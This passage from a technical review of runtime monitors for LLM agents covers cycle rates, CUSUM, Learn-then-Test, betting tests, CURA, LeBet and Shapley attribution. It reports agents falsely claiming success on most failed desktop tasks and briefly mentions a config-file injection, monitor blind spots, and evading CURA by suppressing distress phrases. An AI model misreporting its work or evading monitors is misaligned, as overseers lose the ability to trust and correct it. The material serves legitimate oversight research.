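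The runtime monitor therefore relies mainly on repetition. It tracks the number of different states the agent visits and the cycle rate, which measures how much the agent returns to states it has already visited. It also raises an alarm if the agent stays in one state for five steps in a row. A person can check any of these by counting steps in the log. The results below include lift, which is the monitor's precision divided by the share of runs that failed. A lift of 1 means a flagged run is no more likely to have failed than the average run.

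| Runs | Precision | Detection rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 |
| τ²-bench, shop | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The SWE-agent result looks strong only because 84.3% of the runs failed. The reported percentages imply that the monitor flagged 322 of 337 failed runs, but also 53 of 63 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 84%. On SWE-smith, another collection of coding runs, it flagged every run, so its precision equals the failure rate, 16%. Both monitors flagged nearly every run, and their precision differs because far more of the SWE-agent runs failed.

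On average, the SWE-agent monitor fired 32% of the way through a run. Cho and colleagues count the remaining 68% as saved computation, but an operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would also have stopped most of the successful runs.

A stricter threshold gives a better idea of what the cycle rate can do. The next table shows results for the cycle rate alone on the same SWE-agent runs, with false-alarm rates calculated from the reported figures.

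| Alarm if the cycle rate exceeds | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 71% | 86.4% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 37% | 90.5% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |

At the strictest threshold, the monitor flagged 38 failed runs and no successful ones. If 38 runs were picked at random, all of them would be failures only about once in a thousand tries, so the cycle rate contains information about failure. The strict setting could stop failing runs automatically, but it would miss almost nine in ten of them.

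The rule may not suit other agents. On WebArena, a collection of web-browsing runs, successful runs averaged 9.9 loops and failed runs averaged 6.4. The cycle rate also tends to rise with run length, because an agent with only a couple of dozen possible states has to revisit them in a long run. Failed SWE-agent runs averaged 99 steps and a cycle rate of 0.924 when the agent got stuck, and 29 steps and a rate of 0.755 when it gave up early.

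### Learning rules about order and content

The state machine drops the content of each call. *TraceAegis* also learns which content normally goes with which action. One of its two test agents works in a clinic, where it matches a patient's symptoms to a department and fetches the department's checklist.

The method first assigns each tool a level according to how early it appears in past runs. The tool that gets the list of symptoms is on level 1, the one that recommends departments is on level 2, and the departments' own tools are on level 3. The method ignores the order of tools within a level, so a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress can get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one.

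It then splits each run into execution units that contain one tool from each level. The run above becomes two units, one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges it with similar rules, such as "arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

A new run goes through two checks. The structural check splits the run into units and raises an alarm if any unit is new. If the run passes, a language model judges whether its content fits the rules. For example, the model would flag foot pain followed by a referral to ear, nose and throat. A person can verify a structural alarm by comparing two sequences. A content alarm depends on the model's judgement of whether two symptoms are similar, but a person can still read the rule and disagree.

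The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that handles a company's purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs contain an unfamiliar, malicious sequence of tool calls, and the other half use a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The researchers tested the method with five language models and compared it with asking the same models directly.

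| Agent | F1 with TraceAegis | F1 of the models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.81 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Purchasing | 0.74 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

On the purchasing runs, the method caught all 150 abnormal sequences with every model, but its content checks caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 cases with wrong content, depending on the model.

The scores also come from a test in which about half of the runs were abnormal. The best clinic result implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If only 5% of runs were abnormal, about 40% of the alarms would be false.

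*TraceAegis* also tested its method at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The method caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the agent's sequence of steps. In one attack it caught, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. That alarm is easy to understand and clearly important, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test.

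### What happens when the agent is updated

*TraceAegis* assumes that new data never invalidate a known relation between tools, but its algorithm contradicts this. Suppose all past runs of the refund agent are L, P, R, E, so the four tools are on levels 1 to 4. Then a run is added in which the agent issued the refund (R) before reading the policy (P): L, R, P, E. A tool's level number can't exceed its earliest position in any run, so R moves from level 3 to level 2, alongside P, and the rule that P comes before R is lost.

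A single bad run among the supposedly normal ones can stop the structural check from catching a skipped step as well as a changed order. Because P and R now share a level, the algorithm splits L, P, R, E into the units L, P, E and L, R, E. If the agent later issues a refund without reading the policy, its run is L, R, E, which matches a known unit and passes the check.

An ordinary update can also cause the checks to miss faulty runs. Suppose the operator adds a fraud check, F, just before the refund. The first new runs, L, P, F, R, E, trigger alarms because F is unfamiliar. Anyone who knows about the update can see why and add the runs to the reference. But R was third in the old runs and F is third in the new ones, so the structural check puts them on the same level. It will then accept runs that do the fraud check after the refund or skip it. A state machine that keeps its old runs will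 also accept a skipped fraud check, because it still has the transition from P to R. The operator can avoid this by discarding the old runs, but the monitor then has to go through another cold start.

Changing only the language model is less disruptive. τ²-bench includes runs by four models with the same tools and tasks. Cho and colleagues emphasise that one machine built from all four models' runs could follow every model's runs, which is unsurprising because it had learned from each of them. A machine built from one model's runs and tested on another's could follow 96% to 99% of the steps on average, depending on the type of task. At 96%, a typical airline run of 25 steps would still include about one step that the machine could not follow. Failure prediction transferred less well, with the average AUROC on the airline tasks falling from 0.926 to 0.773 when the training and test runs came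 from different models.

Rules can also come from the operator's documents. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a language model reads an agent's instructions and tool descriptions and extracts only the rules explicitly written in them, such as which tool must not follow which. An operator can repeat this after an update without waiting for new runs. *AutoSpec* (2026) instead uses people's labels of the agent's actions as safe or unsafe to revise existing rules. Its rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 on code-execution runs and 0.93 on runs by agents in physical environments, but the method needs labelled mistakes.

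### Recomputing the result

One of the written rules described earlier is Dubey's check that recomputes an agent's stated total. It needs no alarm threshold. If an order lookup returns items at $40 and $50 and the refund agent promises the customer $100, the check reports a mismatch between $100 and $90. A person can confirm the mismatch by adding the two prices. A second check confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

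| Runs | Caught by the total | Caught by both checks | False alarms | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54%, with 11 of 63 false alarms |
| First batch, more random sampling | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40%, with 6 of 38 false alarms |
| 120 later runs | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | Not reported |

On the later runs, which were not used to design the checks, recomputing the total caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs with invented content.

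Much of the success comes from the list of required calls, which raised detection from 54% to 93% on the later runs. For Dubey's tasks, it is clear in advance what the agent has to do, but on τ-bench the required calls depend on the customer's request, so nobody can write the list before understanding that request.

A third check compares each tool result with the formats that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs, which suggests a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. With only 64 runs, the same result would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. The check caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of those with loops, but none of the other injected faults. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault, early enough for an operator to intervene.

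Like any check on telemetry, these checks miss plausible but wrong values and results that aren't in the log. The first check also works only on tasks that have a total. An agent could pass all three while working on the wrong customer's order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks and reached a similar conclusion, that the value of formal rules depends as much on what the log records as on what the rules can express.

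Telling the agent which check failed can also help it correct itself. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. It succeeded 16% of the time with no extra information, 36% with a general instruction to check its work, and 45% when told which check had failed. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking the agent to review its work.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

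On four collections of runs, an LSTM (a neural network that learns from sequences) was 8 to 19 percentage points more accurate than Cho and colleagues' state machine at predicting an agent's next action. On a fifth, SWE-smith, they report 100% accuracy for the state machine and 86% for the LSTM, but a perfect score is hard to reconcile with the state machine's average surprise of 0.64 bits per step.

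Readable checks can also be worse at predicting failure. On SWE-agent, a score for excessive cycling had an AUROC of 0.697, while a classifier that combined 200 decision trees reached 0.799. The classifier's inputs have clear names, such as the average length of messages about edits, but a person could not easily follow how the trees combine them. Some of the classifier's advantage comes from having more information, since the cycling score does not use message lengths or errors.

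Cho and colleagues also fitted hidden Markov models, whose states are inferred statistically and have no labels. With the same number of states, these models could follow about as many steps as the readable machines, so opacity alone brings no benefit here.

When someone can write down what success requires, a readable check is often more accurate than a language model acting as judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate desktop software, compared both with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A hard-coded check agreed with the humans on 113 and a language-model judge on 95. The check could read the application's exact state, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots and the agent's log. In a small pilot of *VReAct* (2026), which adds verification steps to an agent that answers questions, fixed rules produced eight of the nine corrections.

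These comparisons don't isolate the effect of readability, because the written checks contain knowledge about the task that the other methods lacked. Such knowledge can matter a lot. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts whether an agent will reach an unsafe state, using handwritten descriptions of unsafe states such as a fork inside a running microwave. When Cho and colleagues tested their own implementation of it without these descriptions, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their tree-based classifier on the same data.

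Writing that knowledge down takes work, and mistakes can make a check brittle. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test for web-browsing agents, has a separate check for each task, and the checks accept different ways of writing the same answer. These checks agreed with a language-model judge 99.87% of the time. *TimeWarp* still uses the judge for two goals that require a subjective assessment.

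## When a deviation becomes an alarm

A baseline gives each step a score, but the operator still has to choose a threshold, the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms, as happened with the cycle rate on the SWE-agent runs. The threshold also affects the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a fault and the alarm. Delay matters for the refund agent because every extra step may be another payment.

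### Adding up surprise

The simplest rule raises an alarm when one step's surprise exceeds a limit. With a limit of 6 bits, the run L, P, R, R, R, E triggers an alarm at the third transition, where the agent first repeats the refund (6.64 bits). But this rule never raises an alarm for an agent whose steps are all slightly odd but below the limit.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect such an agent because it carries evidence from one step to the next:

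$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+s_t-k),\qquad W_0=0.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of step $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary surprise. The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The table, calculated from unrounded surprises, shows the triple refund with $k=1.5$ and $h=8$.

| Move | Surprise in bits | Surprise minus 1.5 | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to P | 0.32 | −1.18 | 0 |
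| P to R | 0.51 | −0.99 | 0 |
| R to R | 6.64 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| R to R | 6.64 | 5.14 | 10.29 |

The cumulative sum fires at the fourth transition, one later than the single-step limit, and by then the agent has issued the third refund. The cumulative sum does better when the evidence is spread over many steps. If every step carries 2.5 bits, the single-step limit never fires, but the sum grows by 1 per step and reaches its threshold of 8 at the eighth step. Something similar would happen if the refund agent got stuck alternating between the order lookup and the policy. Those moves alternately carry 0.32 and 4.32 bits, so none exceeds the single-step limit of 6 bits, but the cumulative sum fires at the tenth transition.

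The allowance $k$ should lie above the average surprise of healthy steps and below the average of faulty ones. In the refund agent's table, the average surprise is at most 1.1 bits after any tool, so $k=1.5$ pulls the sum back towards zero during healthy work. The floor at zero keeps a long healthy stretch from offsetting later faults. Without it, 20 steps of 0.5 bits would take the sum to −20, and the two repeated refunds would raise it only to about −10.

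Lowering $h$ shortens the delay. With $h=4$, the run of 2.5-bit steps would set off an alarm after four steps instead of eight, but a single repeated refund would also set one off, even if the agent had a good reason for it.

The rule comes from a statistical problem in which a stream of numbers follows one known distribution $f$ until some unknown moment and another known distribution $g$ afterwards. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) gives the classic version, which adds $\ln(g/f)$ at each step, the surprise under the healthy distribution $f$ minus the surprise under the faulty distribution $g$. For a given average time between false alarms, this version has the shortest possible worst-case average delay in detecting the change.

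Agents can fail in many ways, so an operator rarely knows $g$, and the rule uses the constant $k$ in place of the surprise under $g$. In the refund agent's table, three moves are possible after each tool, and an agent that chose among them at random would have a surprise of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, under its own distribution. Setting $k=1.5$ therefore comes close to testing whether the agent has started to pick tools at random. The rule isn't guaranteed to be the fastest at detecting other faults.

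### Guarantees about false alarms

An operator could try several thresholds on past healthy runs and keep the lowest one that raises alarms on fewer than 10% of them. But the false-alarm rate on new runs would tend to be higher, because the operator chose the threshold for its good result on the old ones. A procedure called Learn-then-Test corrects for this. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, apply it to agents that operate a desktop computer:

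1. Split the successful runs into two sets, fit the monitor on one of them, and freeze it.
2. List candidate thresholds from highest to lowest, and count how many of the held-out successes set off an alarm at the highest.
3. Calculate how likely so few alarms would be if the true false-alarm rate were at the permitted limit $\alpha$. If the probability is at most 5%, accept the threshold and test the next one down.
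4. Stop at the first threshold that fails the test, and use the last one that passed.

The true false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with at least 95% confidence. The remaining 5% allows for the chance that the held-out runs set off unusually few alarms. For a limit of 10%, 29 held-out successful runs without an alarm are enough, since $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%. If one run sets off an alarm, the operator needs 46 runs in total. A limit of 1% takes 299 runs without an alarm, about three times the 99 needed for an average false-alarm rate of 1% without a stated confidence level.

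The test assumes that the held-out successful runs and future healthy runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the test counts whole runs. The assumption fails if the agent's model, tools or tasks change, or if an operator counts four attempts at the same task as four independent runs.

A betting test instead gets its guarantee from an imaginary gambler who starts each run with $1 and bets at every step that something is wrong. If the run is healthy, the odds are fair, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, implies that the probability of $1 ever growing to $100 in a fair game is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. A monitor that raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

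Suppose 10% of the tool calls in healthy runs return an error. A fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 5.5 after an error and by 0.5 otherwise, because $0.1\times5.5+0.9\times0.5=1$. Three errors in a row turn $1 into $166, which exceeds the $100 threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. One successful call among the three errors would leave $83, too little to raise an alarm.

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far in the run. An overall error rate of 10% doesn't ensure this, because agents' errors come in clusters. If a refund service goes down for a minute, a healthy agent that keeps retrying will get several errors in a row. Suppose half of all errors are followed by another. After an error, the next bet multiplies the money by an average of $0.5\times5.5+0.5\times0.5=3$, so the bet favours the gambler and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

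The betting guarantee holds at every step, so it still holds when run lengths change, provided the bets stay fair. A Learn-then-Test threshold calibrated on runs of up to 100 steps may not hold for runs of 500, because the cumulative sum has more chances to cross it. Kumar and colleagues tried both approaches with a 10% limit on false alarms. Their betting version raised false alarms on 9.7% of successful runs. It raised alarms earlier than the cumulative sum but caught fewer failures.

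### CURA: alarms for an agent that uses a desktop

Kumar and colleagues monitored an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on an Ubuntu desktop. One task was to brighten an image on a slide and save the result under a given name. The same language model, qwen3.7-plus, checked whether each task was feasible, planned it, and carried it out. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

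The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and the model provider's content filter stopped one. The agent's prompt may be one reason, because it reserved the tool for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question the feasibility check. In seven cases the check wrongly let an impossible task through, and in four of them the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but then deferred to the check. A weaker open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks.

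CURA, the monitor, reads the agent's telemetry and makes no language-model calls of its own. At each step it combines six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, text length and change of screen are for that type of action
- how far the next screenshot differs from a prediction fitted on successful runs
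- the number of tokens the agent produced
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is, which counts against an alarm

CURA expresses each signal in standard deviations from its average in successful runs, adds these values, and feeds the total into a cumulative sum with $k=0.5$. It uses Learn-then-Test to set the alarm threshold. The table shows results for three permitted false-alarm rates.

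| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The actual false-alarm rates are lower than the permitted ones because the test includes a safety margin. Kumar and colleagues also measured them on the same successes they used to choose the thresholds, which biases the rates downward. In a stricter check, they split the successes into three sets 200 times and measured false alarms only on runs not used for fitting or calibration. With a permitted rate of 10%, the average false-alarm rate was 5.6% and the detection rate was 41%. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, about as often as the guarantee allows.

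The last column shows warning time rather than detection delay, because nobody marked the step at which each failure began. The strictest threshold has the longest median warning time because it catches mainly the longest failures, which still have many steps left when the alarm is raised. In any single run, a higher threshold can only delay the alarm.

CURA may detect only run length, which is a confound here as it was for activation distances. When Kumar and colleagues scored complete runs, an eight-signal version of CURA had an AUROC of 0.828, which was not statistically significantly different from the 0.802 for the total number of output tokens. They then used Learn-then-Test to calibrate two simpler alarms, one that accumulates token counts and one that fires at a fixed step.

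| Permitted false-alarm rate | CURA | Token count | Fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% (step 74) |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% (step 40) |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% (step 26) |

CURA's detection rates come from the three-way splits, while the simpler alarms' rates come from the same runs used to calibrate them, which slightly favours the simpler alarms. CURA still leads by about five of the 71 failures at the 10% level. An operator who simply raised an alarm at step 40 would catch most of the failures that CURA catches.

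CURA works best on long, unproductive runs. At the 10% level, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that involve several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none of the five on word-processor and media-player tasks. The failures it missed were mostly short runs with little repetition that ended in a confident false claim. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, so its behaviour looked normal.

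The false-alarm rate also varied by task. It was 10.8% on tasks that used several applications and zero on the 41 successful image-editing and operating-system tasks. The guarantee covers only the average over all tasks, so an operator whose users mostly ask for complicated work would see more false alarms than the guarantee suggests. When Kumar and colleagues gave the planning role to a stronger model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

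One remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of work. Guo and Su do this for software that predicts where nearby road users will go. Its errors fall into a low-error mode, common on highways, and a high-error mode, common at busy junctions. Their monitor infers the current mode from the size of the latest error and adjusts the threshold to match. But a fault that makes errors larger can look like a switch to the high-error mode. For the refund agent, it would be safer to take the mode from the request, with one threshold for single refunds and another for batches such as the 40 refunds after a cancelled concert. Each threshold would need its own healthy runs to set it.

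How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the operator does next. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, stopping the desktop agent at every alarm would have saved 28% of its output tokens but cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Kumar and colleagues also tried a gentler response, in which an alarm called in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to correct the agent up to twice. Using the 20% threshold, they reran 70 of the failed tasks. The alarm fired on 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Giving Opus 5 the planning role on every failed task also led to 23 successes. However, Kumar and colleagues say that about 13 of the changes in each group could be due to chance, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that CURA had flagged, and eight of those failed. The overall share of solved tasks rose to 84.5%.

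These results come from one agent on one benchmark, in a preprint that nobody has replicated. An agent trained to evade the monitor could suppress several of the signals the monitor uses, for example by leaving out phrases such as "not working".

### LeBet: readable rules and a running bet

CURA's alarm is a sum of six standardised signals, so a person has to inspect the run to see what was wrong. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a betting test with rules that people can read. Its monitor, LeBet, has a list of rules, each with one condition or several joined by "and", and fires at a step if any rule is true.

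A language model proposed types of conditions, such as repeated actions, tool errors and edits to files. Varying their numbers and time windows and adding their negations gave 5,356 conditions. A search program then tried adding and removing rules and conditions, looking for the set of rules with the largest gap between how often the monitor fires in failed runs and in successful ones.

LeBet turns the firings into a bet. With $X_s=1$ if the monitor fires at step $s$ and 0 otherwise, the gambler's money after $t$ steps is

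$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}.$$

The reference rate $p_0$ is the firing rate at which the bet is fair, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the stake. The earlier bet on tool errors has this form, with $p_0=0.1$ and $e^\lambda=11$. LeBet stops a run when $E_t$ reaches 100, but never before step 50.

Chen and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in open-source software, with an agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120. The search produced seven rules with ten conditions in total, and the reference rate was 0.78. In the training data, the running average stayed at or below 0.68 from step 50 onwards in 31 of the 34 successful runs, while it stayed at or above 0.88 in 59 of the 146 failed runs.

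With these settings, each step on which the monitor fires multiplies the money by 1.065, and each silent step multiplies it by 0.768. One silent step cancels about four firings, so the money grows only if the monitor fires on more than 81% of steps. If it fires on every step, the money reaches 100 at step 73.

| 120 evaluation runs | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 29 | 3 |
| Not stopped | 69 | 19 |

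LeBet saved 34.46% of the input and output tokens. It stopped 29.6% of the runs that would have failed and 13.64% of those that would have succeeded. The 13.64% is uncertain because it is three of only 22 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 35%. Early stopping raised the share of finished runs that solved the task from 18.33% to 21.59%, but it reduced the number of solved tasks from 22 to 19. The evaluation compared LeBet only with letting every run finish, so it is unclear whether a plain step limit would have done as well.

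A false-stop rate of 13.64% is compatible with the threshold of 100, which limits false alarms to 1% only if the bets are fair. Fairness requires healthy runs to stay below the reference rate, but the learning procedure allows 10% of the training successes to exceed the level used to set that rate. Chen and colleagues' guarantee therefore adds further terms to the 1%, some of which depend on how much the learned rules would change if the training runs were slightly different. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that future successes do not differ systematically from past ones, and likewise for failures.

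Several of the rules are easy to connect with trouble. For example, one fires when the agent has repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps. Others are harder to interpret. The sixth rule fires when the agent has repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps and has fewer than 32 repeated failures, so it picks out agents that rarely repeat themselves. The seventh requires two tool errors in the first 20 steps and few failed tests since, so it can keep firing on an agent whose tests are going well.

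LeBet stopped two evaluation runs at step 73, one that would have failed and one that would have succeeded. In the first, the agent kept trying to replace code it could not find. In the second, it changed the default permissions for uploaded files. The monitor fired on every step of both runs, so the gambler's money followed the same curve in each. A person who opened the second alarm would have found that the sixth and seventh rules were true, as reported, but would have learned little about whether to stop the agent.

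Early stopping also depends on how the early steps of failed runs are labelled in the training data. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on 2,183 runs of web-browsing agents. When they labelled every step of a failed run as failing, the predictors stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs at a risk threshold of 0.5, because good and bad runs often start the same way. When they labelled only the steps from the first uncorrected critical error onwards, the share fell to about 28%. Part of the drop may come from keeping the threshold at 0.5, since fewer "failing" labels lower the predicted risk everywhere.

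They also measured how many failures their predictors could stop at or after that first error. The best version on each benchmark caught 24.2% and 22.6% of failures when allowed to stop at most 5% of successful runs, and 44.3% and 44.5% when allowed to stop up to 20%. They chose the alarm thresholds on the same runs they report, so these figures are not guaranteed to hold on new runs.

### When bad runs are rare

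Of the 32 runs that LeBet stopped, 91% were failures. However, 82% of all the evaluation runs were failures, so stopping 32 at random would have looked nearly as good. Precision follows from the share of runs that are bad ($b$), the detection rate ($d$) and the false-alarm rate ($f$):

$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

The next table applies CURA's rates at the 10% level, $d=0.423$ and $f=0.066$, to three mixes of runs.

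| Runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 bad, 290 healthy (the OSWorld tasks) | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 500 bad, 9,500 healthy | 212 | 627 | 25% |
| 10 bad, 9,990 healthy | 4 | 659 | 0.6% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows: an alarm multiplies the odds that a run is bad by $0.423/0.066$, or about 6.4. On the OSWorld tasks, this raises the odds from about 1 to 4 to about 3 to 2. With 10 bad runs in 10,000, the odds are 1 to 999 before an alarm and about 1 to 156 after it. A person would have to read about 660 transcripts to find four bad runs, and the other six would set off no alarm.

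The false-alarm guarantee holds in every row, because 659 false alarms among 9,990 healthy runs is still 6.6%. The guarantee limits the share of healthy runs that the monitor flags, but not the share of alarms that are false. The estimate of four correct alarms may also be too high, because CURA's detection rate comes from failures in which the agent mostly struggled for a long time. The rare run that an operator most fears, such as one that leaks customer data, may be short and without visible struggle.

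A stricter threshold helps only a little. At CURA's 5% level, the same 10,000 runs would produce about three correct alarms and 240 false ones. A second check on the flagged runs helps more. The language-model judge that Dubey measured caught 54.8% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.2% of good ones. If it reviewed the 663 alarms, about two correct alarms and 34 false ones would remain. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the monitor's, which is unlikely because both may misclassify the same unusual runs.

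If 10 in 10,000 runs are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.04%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be correct. To certify that rate with Learn-then-Test, an operator would need about 7,100 held-out healthy runs from the same version of the agent, none of which raised an alarm.

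## Which input or action an alarm points to

An alarm is more useful if it shows which part of the run triggered it. Alarm attribution divides a monitor's score among the inputs used to calculate it, such as sensor readings, tool calls or steps. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) treats attribution as a separate task from detection. Calculating the score is straightforward given a baseline, but deciding how much each input contributed is harder.

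An attribution describes only how the monitor computed its score, but people can easily mistake it for an explanation of the agent's decision or of the failure. Suppose the refund agent pays three refunds on one order and the attribution points to the second and third. Explaining the decision would require finding out why the model refunded again, perhaps because its prompt tells it to make sure customers get their money. To explain the failure, someone would have to find what change would have led to a single refund, which researchers can test by replaying the run. If a monitor's score mostly reflects run length, an accurate attribution will point to the length, whatever went wrong.

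Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, point out that locating a fault rigorously requires a causal model of the system. Operators usually lack one, so they settle for attributing the anomaly score to the inputs. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly warns that its rankings of suspect sensors describe how the detector's score responds to changed inputs and may not match physical causes.

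### Reading off the largest term

When a score is a sum, each term's attribution is its share of the total. The two repeated refunds account for 13.3 of the triple refund's 14.2 bits, or 94%. The same method works for a cumulative sum, using what each step has added since the sum was last at zero. In the earlier example, each repeated refund added 5.14 bits. The alarm fired at the second repeat, so a person who opened only that step would see half of the evidence.

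The terms need a common scale, because a variable that is always hard to predict would otherwise top every list. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting* therefore measures each variable's surprise against its mean and standard deviation in healthy data. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) also reports, with no extra computation, whether each value was too high or too low, so an engineer can see that a delay was too long and not only that it was abnormal.

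Dubey's monitor uses the largest of its three channel totals instead of their sum, so an alarm points to the channel with the largest total. However, he does not report testing how often that is the channel the fault disturbed. Removing the uncertainty channel left the AUROC unchanged on four collections of runs, so that channel may rarely matter.

The largest terms can also point to a fault's symptoms instead of its location. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such attributions, built from a cloud storage system that reports 171 metrics every minute. It contains 215 runs of about 18 hours each, many of them with a deliberate fault, such as a disconnected disk, a server cut off from the network or a killed storage process. The ground-truth labels are the metrics of the components where the faults were introduced. Cutting off a server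 disturbs metrics across the whole system, but the labels include only that server's metrics. A ranking by share of the score could therefore put another server's metrics first and send an engineer to a healthy machine.

### Dividing a joint score between two sensors

Correlated variables create a further problem, because part of the surprise comes from how they combine. Suppose one sensor measures the temperature of a robot's motor and another the temperature of the casing that the motor heats. Both readings are in standard deviations from their healthy means, and their correlation is 0.8. The casing sensor is faulty and reads 5, while the motor sensor is healthy and reads exactly 0. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, the surprise of the pair is

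$$v(1,2)=\frac{x_1^2-2(0.8)\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{2(1-0.8^2)}=34.7,$$

using natural logarithms and leaving out constants that don't depend on the readings. The motor reading alone has a surprise of 0 and the casing reading alone 12.5. The remaining 22.2 comes from the disagreement between them, since the motor sensor would normally read about 4 when the casing sensor reads 5.

The chain rule assigns this remainder to whichever sensor comes second. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's gains among its members, averages each sensor's share over all possible orders.

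| Method | Motor sensor (healthy) | Casing sensor (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Motor first, then casing given motor | 0 | 34.7 |
| Casing first, then motor given casing | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Shapley value | 11.1 | 23.6 |

For $N$ variables, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all variables and $v(S)$ is the surprise of the readings in the subset $S$. Each term measures how much surprise the variable adds to a particular subset.

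The healthy motor sensor gets about a third of the score, although its reading is exactly average. If the faulty sensor read 10 instead of 5, the healthy sensor's value would rise from 11.1 to 44.4. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) demonstrated this effect in a simulation with the same correlation. The simulation generated 20 million pairs of readings and added a constant to the second sensor's reading in half of them, but never altered the first sensor's. As the constant grew from 1 to 20, the probability that a test based on Shapley values wrongly flagged the first sensor approached 1. A test based on the surprise of the first sensor's reading alone was unaffected.

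Blum and colleagues also prove that both tests make the same decisions when the variables are independent. The Shapley calculation is then unnecessary, and it can take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. The 43 numbers that Dubey records per step have about 8.8 trillion subsets.

A sensor's own surprise isn't always the better choice. If the motor sensor read 1.5 and the casing sensor −1.5, each would have a surprise of only 1.1, but together they would have 11.25, so looking at each sensor separately would miss most of the anomaly. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, found Shapley values more helpful than each variable's raw error in numerical examples with correlated variables. Takeishi and Kawahara later proposed a version for other detectors, which gives a missing variable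 the value that minimises the anomaly score. With no limit on that value, their version gives the two temperature sensors the same 11.1 and 23.6.

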